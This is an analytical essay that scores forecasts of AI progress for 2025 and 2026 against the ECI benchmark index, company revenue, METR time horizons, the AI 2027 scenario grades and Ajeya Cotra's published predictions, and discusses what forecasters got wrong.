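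The ratios in the last column average 1.2, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.4. If forecasts of the ECI missed by the same proportion, a 15-point forecast would need a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, close to the larger of the values used earlier (4 and 6). An index of dozens of tests should be steadier than a single test, so 5.5 is probably too high, but the size of these misses is a reason not to go below 4.

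Views about the distant future hardly affected accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about as accurate.

The survey also asked for probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The medians' Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.26. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. But three related decisions by one company are too few to judge the forecasters with much confidence. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

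### Revenue and the wrong trend

The forecasters were least accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by December 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also seem to have assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, and even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

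Todd describes a pattern that they could have used. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Starting from $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic, and taking 3.5 for OpenAI's growth, the forecast for the end of 2025 would have been:

5.5 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 10 ≈ $28 billion

That's close to the real total, although the growth rates are based partly on hindsight. Another year at the same rates gives about $157 billion. Total growth then rises from 4.4-fold to 5.6-fold because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total, even though neither company has sped up. The ECI frontier can speed up in the same way if a company that improves faster than its rivals takes the lead and keeps it.

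### Was 2025 fast or slow?

People who followed the same models in 2025 disagreed about whether progress had sped up. The frontier gained 12.4 ECI points that year, compared with 16.5 in 2024. But Redwood Research later estimated that METR's time horizon grew at nearly twice its long-run pace in 2025.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. A gain of 12.4 points is 0.8 times the trend since April 2024 and 1.5 times the trend before then. The date assigned to o3 also matters. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and released it the following April. Its announced results raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. FrontierMath rose by 39 percentage points during the forecast period if counted from the old score, but by 17 if counted from o3's. More than half of the year's apparent progress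 on both tests therefore depends on whether o3 is counted in 2024 or 2025.

### The pace of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project measured 2025 against a much more aggressive standard, its own scenario *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then surpass people at everything by the end of 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace through the end of 2025.

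This number depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the graders first averaged within each category to keep compute from dominating, and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figures because their uncertainty is mostly about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute, not how much compute there will be. That's reasonable, but the difference between the two methods is too large for many one-year forecasts.

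The forecast for coding uplift scored especially badly. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to readers on its blog that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because it wrote the scenario before METR published its study showing that AI tools slowed developers down. By late 2025, uplift had reached about the level the project thought it had started from, so the low grade mostly reflects the error in the starting estimate. Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario, as one of the graders noted in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

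By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate to 70–90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the graders had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions and changed how they scored uplift. If both grades did measure average speed since April 2025, reality would have covered 5.9 months of the scenario in the first nine months (at 65%) and 12.8 in the full 16 months (at 80%, the midpoint of the new range). That is about seven scenario months in the seven months between the gradings, which is the pace AI 2027 predicted.

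Neither grade measures whether a year beat its trend. The scenario assumes that progress speeds up, so actual progress can be slower than the scenario and still accelerate. If the scenario ran at 1.5 times the normal rate over some period, progress at 65% of its pace would be about the normal rate, and progress at 90% would be 1.35 times the normal rate.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey even though she overestimated nearly every benchmark and expected only about $17 billion of revenue. On 14 January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of that year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, including a median of 169 for the top ECI score. The record was then 154 and had been growing by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast was almost exactly on trend.

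Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 174, five points above Cotra's year-end median of 169. Bogaart and colleagues put the previous record, by GPT-6 Astra, at 169, so a model had already reached her median by early September, when OpenAI released Astra. (An earlier edition of the index gave Astra 166, which would have made Fable 5.2 the first to reach it.) A five-point miss isn't a bad result. If her forecast had been a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, a score of at least 174 would have had an 11% chance, or 20% with a standard deviation of 6.

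She gave no range for the ECI, so her forecast doesn't directly imply a chance of an above-trend year, but her other answers suggest a minimum. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026, and 5% to AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in any field. It's hard to see how the second could happen without far more than 22.5 points of progress, so she should have given an above-trend year at least a 5% chance.

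For revenue she did give a range, with a median of $110 billion, a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She called the median a roughly fivefold increase, but from $30.5 billion it's only 3.6-fold. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the median and upper figure, gives a 40% chance of matching the 4.8-fold growth of 2025. It gives an 18% chance of growing 1.5 times as fast as that, which would have meant $320 billion. If the 8-fold annualised growth that Todd found early in 2026 continued all year, revenue would reach about $244 billion. That is more than double her median but inside her range, so the trend she used was too low but her range was suitably wide.

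### A time horizon nobody can read

Cotra's median for METR's longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours. The range around it implied a one-in-three chance of growth at 1.5 times the long-run rate, as calculated earlier. She soon decided she had been "much too conservative" about software. By early March, 24 hours looked clearly too low to her, though the forecast may never be properly scored.

Progress became harder to measure with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of the model's time horizon doubled the previous record in two months, but had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling, so the estimate was compatible with both a sharp acceleration and none at all. Mythos set the next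 record at roughly 17 hours, according to Globaia, but METR trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours.

A forecast about the 80% horizon would have remained testable for longer. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus points out that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement if a model has to succeed 80% of the time. He also cites a chart by Naam that puts Mythos not far off trend on the ECI, even though the model exceeded the range of another measure.

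The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did use the 80% horizon. In spring 2026 its medians for the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours, and METR's measurements had nearly reached that range by 8 May. At four months per doubling, the horizon would grow almost fourfold between then and the end of December. The medians could be right only if progress nearly stopped in May. The panel got the trend or its starting point wrong, and a slightly wider range wouldn't have fixed that.

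### Ten tasks, scored in August

Cotra had also listed ten tasks in January. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance for each of the harder ones. In August she reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video games | Play Pokémon like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
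| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival quality | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

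She concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, which is consistent with a rough count. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of December (four easy and one hard). If successes arrived evenly, about three would have come in the first 60% of the period, but she counted roughly four.

One task more or less would change that result, and two of the four successes were judgement calls. For example, AI systems had solved open maths problems, but people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper. She also delegated much of the scoring to two AI models, Fable and Sol, which sometimes disagreed. The timing of her check wasn't neutral either, because she returned to the list when one prediction seemed to have failed.

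Still, the tasks gave a better warning than the ECI, which remained below its trend at the start of September. Cotra said she wouldn't mechanically raise her probabilities of extreme outcomes. Tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so fast progress through her list is weaker evidence about weddings or research than about mathematics and games.

### One year, several speeds

OpenAI's figures from its own research show that one set of results can support two verdicts. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

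These four numbers are enough for a rough time horizon. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale) and draw METR's kind of curve through them:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The horizon doubled about every five months at 50% success, but would take more than a year and a half to double at 80%. Success rose most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. This could explain why Naam, who looks at 80% success, finds such slow growth inside OpenAI. The 80% horizons fall far below two hours, where the data start, so they are much less reliable than the success rates.

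The same year looks different again on other measures:

| Measure | Reading for 2026 | Compared with its trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | 19 points by 9 November | 1.3 times the rate since April 2024 |
| METR's 50% time horizon | About 17 hours in April | Unreadable |
| Anthropic's own index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Above trend, for one company |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Success up by 22–23 percentage points since March | No earlier figures to compare |
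| Revenue of leading companies | 8-fold annualised, early in the year | 1.3 times the growth rate of 2025 |

Cybersecurity results also beat forecasts in 2025, even though the ECI fell short of its trend that year. Cybench scores rose by 47 percentage points, 1.7 times the increase forecasters expected.

The reading from Anthropic surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 starts at the top of Greenblatt's, which looks too narrow in hindsight, though some of the acceleration METR reports has causes other than AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of the 1.9-fold acceleration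 is a return to a normal pace.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, so a flaw in the tests could make the ECI and time horizons speed up together. On that view, even the well-documented acceleration of 2024 might come partly from the tests. Revenue would be a useful check because it doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it can also rise when customers start using capabilities that models already had.

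### Scoring the 15%

The 2026 result can't fairly test the starting probability of 15%, because that year's gain helped set the spread behind it. A weaker test uses the rolling two-year baseline, on which 2024 reached a multiple of 1.5 but 2025 and 2026 (so far) didn't. A forecast of 15% every year would have given this sequence a probability of 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 11%. A forecast of 5% would have given it 4.5%, and a forecast of 33% would have given it 15%. The record is therefore weak evidence, favouring 15% over 5% by 2.4 to 1 and 33% over 15% by 1.4 to 1.

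Forecasts without probabilities are harder still to learn from because they don't show how confident the forecasters were. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, graded ten of its predictions from 2025 and found two hits, five partial hits and three misses. In earlier years, 31 of its 59 predictions were hits. The drop could mean that AI became harder to predict or that the report made bolder predictions.

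### What people have forecast for 2027

One published projection for 2027 already looks slow. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extrapolates a four-month doubling time and projects a time horizon of one month (167 working hours) on software tasks by the end of 2027. That trend implies about 4.5 hours in April 2026, when Mythos scored roughly 17 hours. Starting from Mythos instead, the same doubling time reaches 167 hours around May 2027. However, this relies heavily on a measurement that METR itself considers unreliable.

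In its grading, the AI Futures Project also estimates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if reality continued at 75% of AI 2027's pace. Infobae reports that METR found no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that could stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But METR's view changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Even if METR is right, the absence of obstacles would only let Anthropic's progress continue at its new rate.
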